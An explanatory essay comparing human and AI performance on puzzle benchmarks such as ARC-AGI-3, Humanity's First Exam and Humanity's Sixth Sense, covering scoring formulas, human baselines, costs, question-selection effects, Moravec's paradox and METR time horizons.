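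momom2 had the revised version in mind when calling the reference noisy and the squared penalty unjustified. The first objection is strong for the last levels of hard games. On the final level of BP35, the reference is the slower of two people, out of 14 who played.

The second objection, to squaring, matters less than it might seem. Suppose every game had six levels and a model completed only the first level of each, using three times the reference number of moves. It would score 0.5%, about what the best models scored at launch, compared with 1.6% without squaring. The early models scored so low mainly because they completed so few levels, and any reasonable formula would have given them low scores. Squaring makes a larger difference to players who finish most levels but with many extra moves, as many people do.

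### What an average tester would score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. It reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with better memory settings, about ten points below the average tester and 62 below the 100% reference.

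OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low human figure and did not explain how it calculated its 48%. A rough check is possible because a player's score on a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels she completed. ARC Prize lists the levels completed in the ten best attempts at each public game. If every game counts equally, the average limit for all attempts is between 59% and 64%, depending on how far the unlisted players got. The average tester could not have scored more than that, even if everyone had moved as efficiently as the reference. Wasted moves could quite plausibly have taken off another 11 to 16 points, so 48% is probably about right. The top of momom2's range of 40 to 80% is not possible for these games.

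The average tester would presumably score lower on the harder hidden games, so comparing OpenAI's figure with a model's score on those games would be misleading.

At the top of the scale, RHAE doesn't reflect how far a model is ahead of the human reference. In one run, GPT-6 Astra made fewer moves than the reference on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level, yet it scored 98.6%. A model that made only 7% fewer moves on every level would have scored 100%. ARC Prize wrote in April that a score of 100% means matching or beating the median person on every level, but this has not been strictly true since the maximum rose to 115%.

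Once a model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually uses about as many moves as people do. Before the launch, the foundation had expected models to waste moves even on games they could solve. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) shows the same pattern in a system that completed 143 of the 183 public levels. The system earned the maximum score on 62% of the levels it completed, but its overall score was 59.4%, mostly because it lost points on the levels it didn't finish.

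A system can use fewer moves than a person without learning faster. The system in that study wrote search programs in Python and worked out whole paths before making a move, and this measure doesn't count that planning. People can also plan ahead, but they had little reason to, because their bonus didn't depend on the number of moves and trying something is often quicker than working it out. Some did restart levels to play them more neatly. Still, people paid to save moves would probably set a baseline that is harder to beat.

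*Witness* partly avoids this problem by also scoring players against the shortest possible solution to each level. That figure doesn't depend on who took part in the human study, but it doesn't account for the moves a newcomer reasonably needs to discover the rules.

### Minutes

Published human times for ARC-AGI-2 differ. In their full report, Chollet and colleagues say that people spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each test grid, or 2.2 minutes on the ones they solved. They later give an "average time for task completion" of 2.7 minutes. These figures are compatible, because an average is usually higher than a median when a few people take very long, and some tasks have more than one grid. The shorter announcement by Chollet and colleagues calls 2.3 minutes an average per task, which seems to be a slip.

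A fourth figure, from the foundation's technical report for ARC-AGI-3, is harder to explain. It puts the average time people take at about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task and about 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 task. But participants made 13,405 attempts at ARC-AGI-2 grids in 515 sessions of 90 minutes, which leaves at most three and a half minutes per grid on average, even if they spent no time on the survey and the tutorial. The claim that ARC-AGI-2 takes ten times as long as ARC-AGI-1 should therefore be treated as a rough impression.

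The games take longer, with a median of 7.4 minutes per attempt at a candidate game for ARC-AGI-3. The median was 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones. The 2,893 attempts took 427.9 hours in total, an average of 8.9 minutes each. None of these figures is the time a typical person would need to solve a typical game, because the time for successful attempts leaves out everyone who gave up, and the time for unsuccessful ones mostly reflects how long people were willing to keep trying.

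A model's time is hard to compare with a person's. The system that completed 143 levels took 8.2 hours for 25 games, or about 20 minutes per game if it played them one after another. But a model's speed depends on the chips it runs on, how busy they are, how much work runs in parallel and which harness it uses. On the games that GPT-6 Astra solved with both of ARC Prize's harnesses at the same effort setting, it was about 3.7 times as fast with one as with the other. People also spend some of their time looking around, pressing keys or colouring in cells rather than thinking.

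Counting the tokens that a model writes removes the effect of the hardware. On those same games, the faster harness used 49% fewer tokens. However, models divide text into tokens differently and vary in how much of their working they write out. Token counts are useful for comparing two runs of one model, but of little use for comparing a model with a person, because people have no equivalent measure.

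### Dollars

Human and model costs can both be measured in dollars. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize compares this with the fee for its human testers, which it puts at $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. On that basis, the model cost 27 times as much per game.

But the model solved nearly every game, while people often failed. At the 42% solve rate on the public games, the foundation paid its testers about $35 per solved game, including the $5 bonus. The model cost roughly ten times as much per solved game, or a smaller multiple if people solve fewer of the hidden games. Neither price covers all the costs. The testers' fee leaves out recruitment, supervision and the room, and the provider decides what to charge for a model run.

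The cost of a run is also a poor guide to how much thinking the model did. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098 to run at its highest effort setting and $49,791 at its lowest. More thinking per move lowered the total cost, presumably because the model needed fewer moves.

When ARC-AGI-2 came out, ARC Prize listed a human cost of $17 per colour-grid task (Johnivan, 2025, *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*). The fees in the later report by Chollet and colleagues work out at $4 to $6 per attempted grid before bonuses, or about $12 to $14 per solved grid with bonuses. The human cost therefore depends partly on whether failed attempts are included.

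In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 cost an estimated $200 per task to score 76% on the easier ARC-AGI-1, and $20,000 per task to score 88%. GPT-5.2 later scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 for $1.90 per task. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* concluded that AI had overtaken people in cost as well as ability. That is correct for the fees in this study, but the cost ratio between people and models isn't fixed, because the price of a model run can fall a hundredfold in a short time and human wages do not.

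ARC Prize also compares costs using the brain's energy use, assuming that a brain uses 20 watts and that electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. A 90-minute session then uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.6 cents, or about 0.067 cents per game. The $342 figure is about 500,000 times higher.

ARC Prize considers the brain's energy a closer match for an AI's cost than the participant's fee, because most of the fee pays for time and willingness to take part. But $342 is a commercial price, which has to cover chips, buildings, staff and possibly a profit, as well as electricity. A fair comparison would be between the energy used by the brain and by the model's chips, but ARC Prize does not report the chips' energy use. The brain may well use less, but the factor of 500,000 does not show how much less.

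## Which easy puzzles do the best models still fail?

The easy puzzles that the best models still fail in December 2026 are mostly questions about pictures and videos. At some point in the previous two years, people clearly outperformed models on each of three other kinds of puzzle: colour grids, small games and trick questions in plain English. AI systems have since caught up with the average person on all three.

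### Gaps that have closed

| Benchmark | Date | Score | System | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | 88% | Early version of OpenAI's o3 | 64% in three attempts, 60% in two |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 24% | Contest winner | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | 91% | Contest winner | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | Best model, official harness | About 48% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 7.8% | Best model, official harness | About 48% |
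| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | About 48% |

The human averages are only a rough guide. Those for ARC-AGI-1 come from public tasks and the one for ARC-AGI-3 comes from public games, while the models were tested on hidden ones. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games are harder than the public ones, which puts the models at a disadvantage on that test.

The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from a yearly contest on private tasks. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won this year with 91.25%, up from last year's 24.03%, and that three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's win as the first grand prize in the contest's history.

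The winning programs run offline, so they can't send the puzzles to a frontier model. The result shows that software built for colour grids can solve nearly all of them. It would be a stronger result if a general-purpose model did so without preparation. Chen's system missed about one task in eleven, although at least two people had solved each task in the evaluation sets.

On ARC-AGI-3, the change took six months. In July 2026, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first of six levels in the game cd82. The low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The model solved all six levels of cd82 when run with OpenAI's own harness.

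ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard harness by September. The remaining gap depends heavily on the test set-up, since Astra scored 99.9% with its provider's memory settings. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has scored 100%.

SimpleBench is the least certain case. It no longer claims that people outperform every model, so some model has presumably passed the human average of 83.7%. But the human sample is small, so a narrow lead would be weak evidence that the model does better than people in general.

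### Sixteen correct answers in a row

Humanity's First Exam, a question set from Google DeepMind, is much easier for people than a late level of an ARC-AGI-3 game. The best models also do very well on it when each answer is scored separately. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 96.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

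The benchmark's main measure, family pass^4, is stricter. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original "seed" question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested average 85.8%.

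GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score, at 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 73.7%, and the weakest model tested scores 18.6%. With 136 families, a score near 92% has a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so the gap between Astra and Fable is clearly real, but a gap of two or three points could be due to chance.

Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times, without web search or code. A standard way to estimate from six runs how often four would all succeed is to take the 15 possible choices of four runs and calculate the share in which every answer is right. If all six answers are right, the prompt gets full credit. One wrong answer reduces the credit to 1/3, because only 5 of the 15 choices avoid it. Two wrong answers reduce it to 1/15, and three or more reduce it to zero. The family's credit is the product of the credits for its four prompts. If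 the researchers used this estimate, a single wrong answer out of 24 lowers a model's credit for that family from 1 to 1/3.

This standard is strict enough that random errors would produce even lower scores than those observed. If each of Astra's answers independently had a 97.8% chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated in a few places.

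The published figures allow a rough estimate of how few families contain Astra's errors. Astra gave 3,264 answers, about 72 of them wrong, and lost the equivalent of about ten families. Under the standard estimate, these figures imply that all its errors lie in 11 to 15 families, where it got about a fifth to a quarter of the answers wrong, and that it made no mistakes in the other 120 or so. Its errors therefore look more like the result of a dozen specific weaknesses than of occasional slips on any kind of puzzle.

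Rojas (2026) warns, in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, that a model with 96 to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks because small errors add up. If errors are independent, a model with 97% accuracy per step would fail more than half of 23-step tasks. But if errors are concentrated in certain kinds of step, the model could finish a much longer task that avoids those steps, and would often fail a short task that repeats them.

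### Which elementary questions go wrong

Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers across the whole test. Misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31%, and miscounted objects make up 23%.

Part of this reflects the mix of questions, since 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image. But those prompts accounted for at least 73% of the errors, so a prompt with an image was about twice as likely to lead to an error as one with only text.

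Among the text questions that remain difficult, thirteen families test whether a model can follow a restriction that goes against what it would normally write, such as a ban or an unusual format. Eight require it to manipulate symbols strictly by rule while ignoring their meaning. Only four families deal with everyday physics, three with basic arithmetic and two with cause and effect.

A question could enter the exam only if at least one model had failed it, so the small numbers suggest that models now rarely get basic sums or simple physics wrong. But the numbers also depend on how many questions Kelly and colleagues wrote in each category, so they are not a clean measurement. Three of the 23 planned categories ended up with no questions, including analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D".

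### How people did on the First Exam

Four human raters also answered the seed questions and averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. That is seven points below GPT-6.2 Astra's single-attempt score. The comparison isn't exact because Astra's score includes the variants, but they seem unlikely to explain a seven-point gap.

The human average may be slightly too high, because a seed stayed in the exam only if at least three of the four raters got it right. Raters who were each right 87.5% of the time, with their mistakes spread evenly, would average about 91% on the questions that remained.

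If the 90.8% refers to the final set, at least one rater failed more than a third of the seeds. Some of these failures were probably lapses of attention or typing errors. A careful person with plenty of time would presumably do better, but the study's users will sometimes be careless or rushed too.

The raters made one attempt each, so their result can't be compared directly with the models' 85.8% on whole families. A person with a 90.8% chance of getting each question right would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time, slightly better than the weakest model. People's errors probably cluster too, which would raise that figure, but nothing in these data suggests it would reach 92%.

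The First Exam is therefore good evidence that models are less dependable than their single-attempt scores suggest. It is not evidence that they are less dependable than people on these questions, and on single attempts the best models appear to be more dependable. This is odd for a benchmark of questions that people find easy, and it weakens the common claim that no person would make such errors.

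### What a picture implies

The largest remaining gap between people and models is on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark that Scale AI and Elorian published in October 2026. Its 522 tasks consist of 288 images and 234 video clips, each with a question about something the scene implies but does not directly show. Twenty people scored 93.1%, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% at its highest effort setting (*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, 2026).

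Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives six examples of easy puzzles that the best models still fail. One is a photograph of a long library shelf filled with law journals, and the question is whether two more white books would fit. They would, in the existing gaps. Another shows horses pulling ploughs, and the question is whether the chains carry the ploughs' weight. They do, because they are taut. A third shows a striped flag against the sky, and the viewer has to say which way the wind is blowing. It is blowing towards the camera.

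GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered these questions three times and got them wrong every time. All three wrongly answered that the shelf had too little space, that the chains were slack, and that the wind was blowing from right to left.

Answers are free text, and graders check them against a list of points that people wrote for each question. An answer has to meet every point, which prevents lucky guesses but may also fail answers that are nearly right. For example, one question about a painted mountain landscape is which side of the frame a traveller with two dogs entered from. The official answer is the bottom edge, and the models answered "the lower-left side", which is at least close. Strict grading probably lowers the models' scores somewhat, but people were graded against the same lists and still passed 93% of the time, so it is unlikely to explain much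 of a 40-point gap.

The scores differ by subject. Elorian divides the tasks into four areas:

| Area | People | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened before or happens next | 97.0% | 58.2% | 38.8 |
| What fits, what is in reach, what others can see | 94.9% | 53.6% | 41.3 |
| Intentions, attention and belonging | 89.1% | 46.1% | 43.0 |
| Patterns and rules that a scene implies | 89.2% | 55.6% | 33.6 |

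People and Astra both score lowest on the social questions, and the gap between them is large in every area. Some models also do worse on video than on images. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 51.3% on images and 36.5% on video, while people scored 94.1% and 91.9%.

Elorian develops AI models, so it has some interest in a benchmark that makes existing ones look poor at vision. It also picked the six examples to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how often several models give the same wrong answer. The overall scores are better evidence, and they leave little doubt that a large gap existed in October.

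Newer models score higher on the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, GPT-6 Sol 31.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 44.6%. Training on the questions probably doesn't explain the gains, since all these models came out before the benchmark. Some of the pictures had been on public websites for years, but the questions and answers had not.

Scale Labs has since listed a new leader, Gemini 4 Argon, at 55.4%. The margin of error is about four points either way, so this is not a reliable improvement on Astra's 53.6%.

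### Failing always and failing sometimes

On the First Exam, the top five models scored 100% on a looser measure, family pass@4, which gives credit for solving a family at least once. They seem able to solve every family, though not every time. For the shelf, the chains and the flag, however, three attempts by three models produced no correct answer. Three failures don't prove that a model can never solve a question, since a model with a 30% chance of success would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. But such a model would be unlikely to give the same wrong answer each time, and even less likely to give the same one as two other models.

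Asking a model the same question several times can correct occasional errors but not consistent ones. If a model answers a question correctly 75% of the time, taking the majority answer from five attempts raises the chance of a correct answer to 90%. If the model always reports that the chains are slack, asking again does not help. Asking another company's model would not have helped either in Elorian's six examples.

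A model can score 54% by solving every task about half the time, or by always solving the same 54% of tasks and failing the rest. The first model is much closer to matching people, because it already gets every task right some of the time.

Consistency also matters on harder material. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) ran models three times on each of 161 questions about scientific images. The leading models solved similar numbers of questions at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon came first by answering 103 questions correctly all three times. The results suggest that new models improve partly by becoming more consistent, but they don't measure the gap between models and people on easy puzzles, because these questions aren't easy for people.

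### How the choice of questions creates part of the gap

Benchmark makers often select questions that some model got wrong, because questions that every model already answers correctly are of little use to them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a set of expert-level questions, excluded those that the leading models of the time could answer. Those models therefore scored low partly because of how the questions were selected.

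The effect can be larger than it seems with easy questions. Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 easy questions, four times each, and keep every question it gets wrong at least once. The table compares two imaginary models with the same overall accuracy. One has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly. The other always gets 900 of the questions right and has a 70% chance on each of the remaining 100.

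| | Slips spread evenly | Real weak spots |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all 1,000 questions | 97% | 97% |
| Questions that the researchers keep | 115 | 76 |
| Score on those questions during selection | 74% | 61% |
| Score on those questions when tested again | 97% | 70% |

The first model gains 23 points on the second test without any improvement. Its errors during selection were due to chance, and the researchers kept the questions it happened to miss. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The second model gains only nine points, because most of the selected questions really are hard for it. Its 70% is a fair measure of its performance on these questions but a very poor estimate of its performance on easy questions in general.

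For the First Exam, Kelly and colleagues selected the seeds in May and June 2026 with a panel of five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1. The November scores come from new runs, mostly on newer models, so they should contain little of the bad luck from the selection. The rise since the summer is probably partly regression to the mean and partly real progress, but separating the two would require the panel's original answers.

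The selection was also fairly mild. A question qualified if it produced at least one error in 20 attempts, four by each of five models. If every model had a 97% chance of success on every question, 46% of all candidate questions would have qualified by chance. The panel also included Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, and a question that only Flash-Lite failed may never have been difficult for the best models. The failure rule applied to the seeds, but three quarters of the prompts are variants. Together, these points suggest that the exam is less biased against the best current models than its selection rule implies, and Astra's 97.8% is consistent with that.

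The gap between people and models is partly due to selecting questions by how well people did on them. The exam excluded any question that two of the four raters failed, even if models answered it well. It therefore leaves out questions that confuse people but are easy for models, and a benchmark made of those would show models well ahead. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of whether models can be trusted with simple things.

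Future editions may keep the gap open in the same way. Google DeepMind is running a public contest until 15 December, with $50,000 in merchandise as prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Rojas reports that the company expects the winning entries to shape later editions. Each edition would then start with new questions that models fail, so a low score would not show that models had stopped improving. The time contributors took to find such questions would be a better measure of progress.

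## Why does ease for people not predict ease for models?

Some benchmarks collect questions that people find easy and models get wrong. A person who can prove a hard theorem can also count coffee mugs, so it is reasonable to expect people who solve hard problems to solve easy ones too. That expectation depends on facts about people that may not hold for a language model.

### Difficulty depends on the solver

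Researchers usually measure a question's difficulty by the share of solvers who answer it correctly, so the result depends on who is tested. The sum 20 + 183, for example, is easy for most adults and hard for most six-year-olds. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that imitate young readers, calculates this share separately for the real readers and the imitations, so every question has two difficulties.

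Test designers often use a formula that gives each solver an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

A solver whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time, and answers a question five units easier correctly 99.3% of the time. This matches the everyday expectation that anyone who sometimes solves the hard questions should almost never miss the easy ones.

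The formula assumes that all solvers would rank the questions in the same order of difficulty. As Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, every answer comes from a particular examinee answering a particular question, and difficulty estimates are dependable only if the examinees represent the population the test is for. Difficulties estimated from adults are therefore valid for adults but may not be valid for language models.

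### Why one test predicts another among people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in nearly every collection of mental tests. People with above-average vocabulary scores also tend to be above average at arithmetic, remembering lists and solving puzzles with shapes. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some think that one general ability contributes to every test, while others think that separate abilities help each other develop, or that different tests draw on some of the same mental processes.

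All of these explanations are about human brains and upbringing. The correlation only describes how people differ from one another, so it gives no information about other kinds of solver. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster than anyone, but this doesn't suggest that it would do well on other tests, as it would for a person.

We can trust a mathematician to count mugs mainly because nearly all adults can do it, whatever their mathematical talent. They have spent years looking at things and handling them, so exams for people don't check such skills. A model that passes a hard exam has shown the skills the exam tests, but it may lack some that the examiners took for granted.

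### Moravec's argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought the skills people take for granted would be the hardest to build. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", supported by much older and mostly unconscious skills.

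Moravec (2000) argues in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors survived by being good at finding food, escaping danger and protecting their young. Seeing feels effortless because the brain has so much machinery for it. Longhand arithmetic is a recent invention, and tens of billions of neurons do it at about one digit per second.

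In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that a computer needs about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the work of the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its capacity at about 100 million MIPS. Yet a person calculating by hand manages less than a millionth of one MIPS, which is less than one part in 100 trillion of that capacity. The brain is much more efficient at chess. The computer Deep Blue, with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, narrowly beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at about a thirtieth of its full efficiency when he played.

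The argument fits the computers of its time well. A one-MIPS machine could do the arithmetic of many clerks but needed hours to analyze one image in depth. The argument is less helpful in 2026. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s, and a single modern AI chip exceeds that, if each of its arithmetic operations counts as an instruction. Unless he greatly underestimated the computing power needed, models do not still misjudge pictures because they lack it.

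### What the paradox fails to predict

Most people now know the argument as "Moravec's paradox", in the looser form that what is hard for people is easy for computers and vice versa. The forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes this version from Moravec's own claim about computing power. It attributes the looser version to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

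The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar objection in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from January 2026. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it looks true because of the tasks AI researchers find interesting. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and programs, and predicting share prices is hard for both, so neither gets much attention.

Focusing on tasks where people and AI differ can make human and machine difficulty look negatively correlated even when the overall correlation is positive. Suppose that, of 1,000 tasks, 400 are easy for both people and AI, 400 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for AI. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then +0.6. If researchers discuss every task on which people and AI differ but only a tenth of the rest, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.43.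 Researchers who build benchmarks of easy puzzles that models fail make this selection on purpose.

The paradox has also been a poor predictor. Computer vision was a standard example of it until about 2012, when deep learning on graphics chips greatly improved object recognition. That counts against the looser version more than against Moravec, who expected perception to improve once computers were fast enough. But nobody could have used either version to predict that models would solve colour grids, small games and trick questions sooner than questions about library shelves, since all of them were easy for people and hard for models. Moravec had even listed intelligence tests, which the colour grids resemble, among the things that computers do easily.

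The evolutionary explanation also doesn't fit reading well. Writing is only about five thousand years old, yet most adults read a sign without effort. Practice evidently makes a skill feel easy too, so the ease of a task doesn't show whether evolution contributed to it.

Narayanan suggests that AI may be held back mainly where it can't get quick, accurate feedback on its answers. His essay also described scientific research as still far from solved for AI, which looks too pessimistic after a year of major mathematical results. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports his point about feedback, because it came in a field where a computer can check every step.

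### Comparing difficulty question by question

The looser paradox implies that models do better on questions that people find harder. Studies of individual questions mostly don't find this. They find that the relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models ranges from strongly positive to almost none.

The best-known study is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). It tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, all released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. Each item's difficulty score, from 0 to 100, was the percentage of people that participants would expect to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and unscrambling the letters of "acknowledgements" scored 97.

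The models generally did worse on items that people were expected to find harder, so expected human difficulty was a useful guide on average. But the models still made errors at almost every difficulty level, however easy. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, and no LLaMA model reached 60% even at the easiest level. Lexin Zhou and colleagues describe how this confuses users, who start to use a model as a calculator once it can add 50-digit numbers and then find that it fails at "Add 3913 and 92".

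Those models are now outdated, and the study left out models that reason at length or use tools. Today's best models rarely get basic sums wrong, but they do miss a few elementary questions, so the broader finding still holds.

Later studies have often found a weaker relation. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated difficulty from models' answers, compared it with several human measures of difficulty, and found little or no positive correlation on most question sets. The correlation was weakly positive for ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and mostly absent or negative for MMLU-Pro, a set of demanding exam questions.

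The two results can be reconciled because they cover different ranges of difficulty. Adding numbers of one to a hundred digits ranges from trivial to hopeless, so people and models are bound to agree on much of what is hard. Among exam questions of roughly similar difficulty, the peculiarities of each solver matter more. The correlation would also be closer to zero if the human measure only roughly reflected people's actual results.

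The difference between people and models is clearer in word puzzles. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used puzzles in which the solver must find words that meet spelling constraints. Models missed some words more than 92% of the time, even though over 80% of people found them. Puzzles that were hard for one model also tended to be hard for the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). That is higher than any model's agreement with people, but the comparison is rough because the first figure is for whole puzzles and the second is for single words.

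People and models probably share some sources of difficulty. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles whose clues lead to a common answer. Of the features it examined, the answer's frequency in news text best predicted a model's success, with a rank correlation of 0.45, while the length of the clues hardly mattered. Common words presumably come to mind more easily for people too, but a correlation of that size leaves most of the differences between puzzles unexplained.

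### Can models reproduce human difficulty?

Test makers would like to estimate difficulty without trying every question on people, so several groups have asked whether models could stand in for examinees. Wenjie Zhou and colleagues used 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had solved. They told models to predict a typical examinee's answers. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, the resulting order of difficulty had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with the students' order.

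They then gave each simulated student a profile, such as one who can subtract simple fractions but can't borrow from a whole number. The correlation rose to 0.86 with random profiles, and to 0.90 when each profile was as common as it was among the real students. This was the largest improvement among the eight model set-ups, so it is a best case. The result suggests that the model had the information needed to work out what students find hard, but that its own answers didn't reflect it.

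A model can have a low correlation in such a study without failing easy questions. If it gets all 15 problems right, its answers don't show which ones were harder for it. In a 2025 study that Wenjie Zhou and colleagues review, the older GPT-3.5, which made more mistakes, reached a rank correlation of 0.87 on a different test. For frontier models, the few remaining errors are therefore more informative than the correlation.

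Models judge difficulty only moderately well when asked directly. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-4.1's agreement with the real levels on a reading and writing test was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. ConvBERT, a far smaller language model, reached 0.63. More capable models tended to treat most of the questions as easy, which may be accurate for those models.

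People and models can find a task hard for different reasons. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools studies of how models mark short answers, found that agreement between human markers did not predict how well models would do. Human markers disagree when an answer is ambiguous or the marking guide is vague, while models often go wrong because of children's spelling or the way software splits unusual words into tokens.

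### A day's work and a glance

The time people need is another possible measure of difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses it for software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

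If human time measured difficulty for models in general, a model with a 27-hour horizon would almost never miss a question that takes people five seconds. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, extending the curve down to five seconds gives a failure rate of about one in 5,000. GPT-6.2 Astra got about one in 45 answers wrong on Humanity's First Exam. Even if the questions took people a minute each, the predicted failure rate would be only about one in 580.

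METR is right not to extend its curve this way. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls AI abilities "jagged" and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A horizon ten thousand times shorter than 27 hours would be about ten seconds. GPT-6 Astra solved just over half of the tasks in Humanity's Sixth Sense, so its horizon for such questions is roughly the time people take to answer them, which is presumably seconds for most of the photographs.

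Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon describes an average over such tasks, so a model with a 27-hour horizon can still fail much shorter ones.

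On a long software task, a model can run its program, read the error message and try again, so an early mistake need not ruin the result. It gets no such feedback when it answers a quick question about a photograph of a shelf. Models also do worse on long tasks when success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

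The 27-hour figure is imprecise. METR generally takes a task's human time from successful attempts, which leaves out people who failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which is still far longer than a glance.

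### When human ease would be a good guide

A puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model, largely because the model learned from different experience, receives the puzzle in a different form and has a different kind of memory.

The form of the puzzle would be the easiest condition to make the same for people and models. Adults would probably find an ARC colour grid much harder if they had to solve it from a table of digits. Their solve rate on the table would be a fairer basis for predicting a model's solve rate on the same table, but none of the ARC studies measured it.

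People and models are hard to match on experience. People have spent years watching objects fall, lean and block each other, whereas models learn mostly from text and images and are then trained on tasks with checkable answers. Models have also been trained on far more text than any person has read, so a familiar-looking question can trigger a standard answer that doesn't fit its wording.

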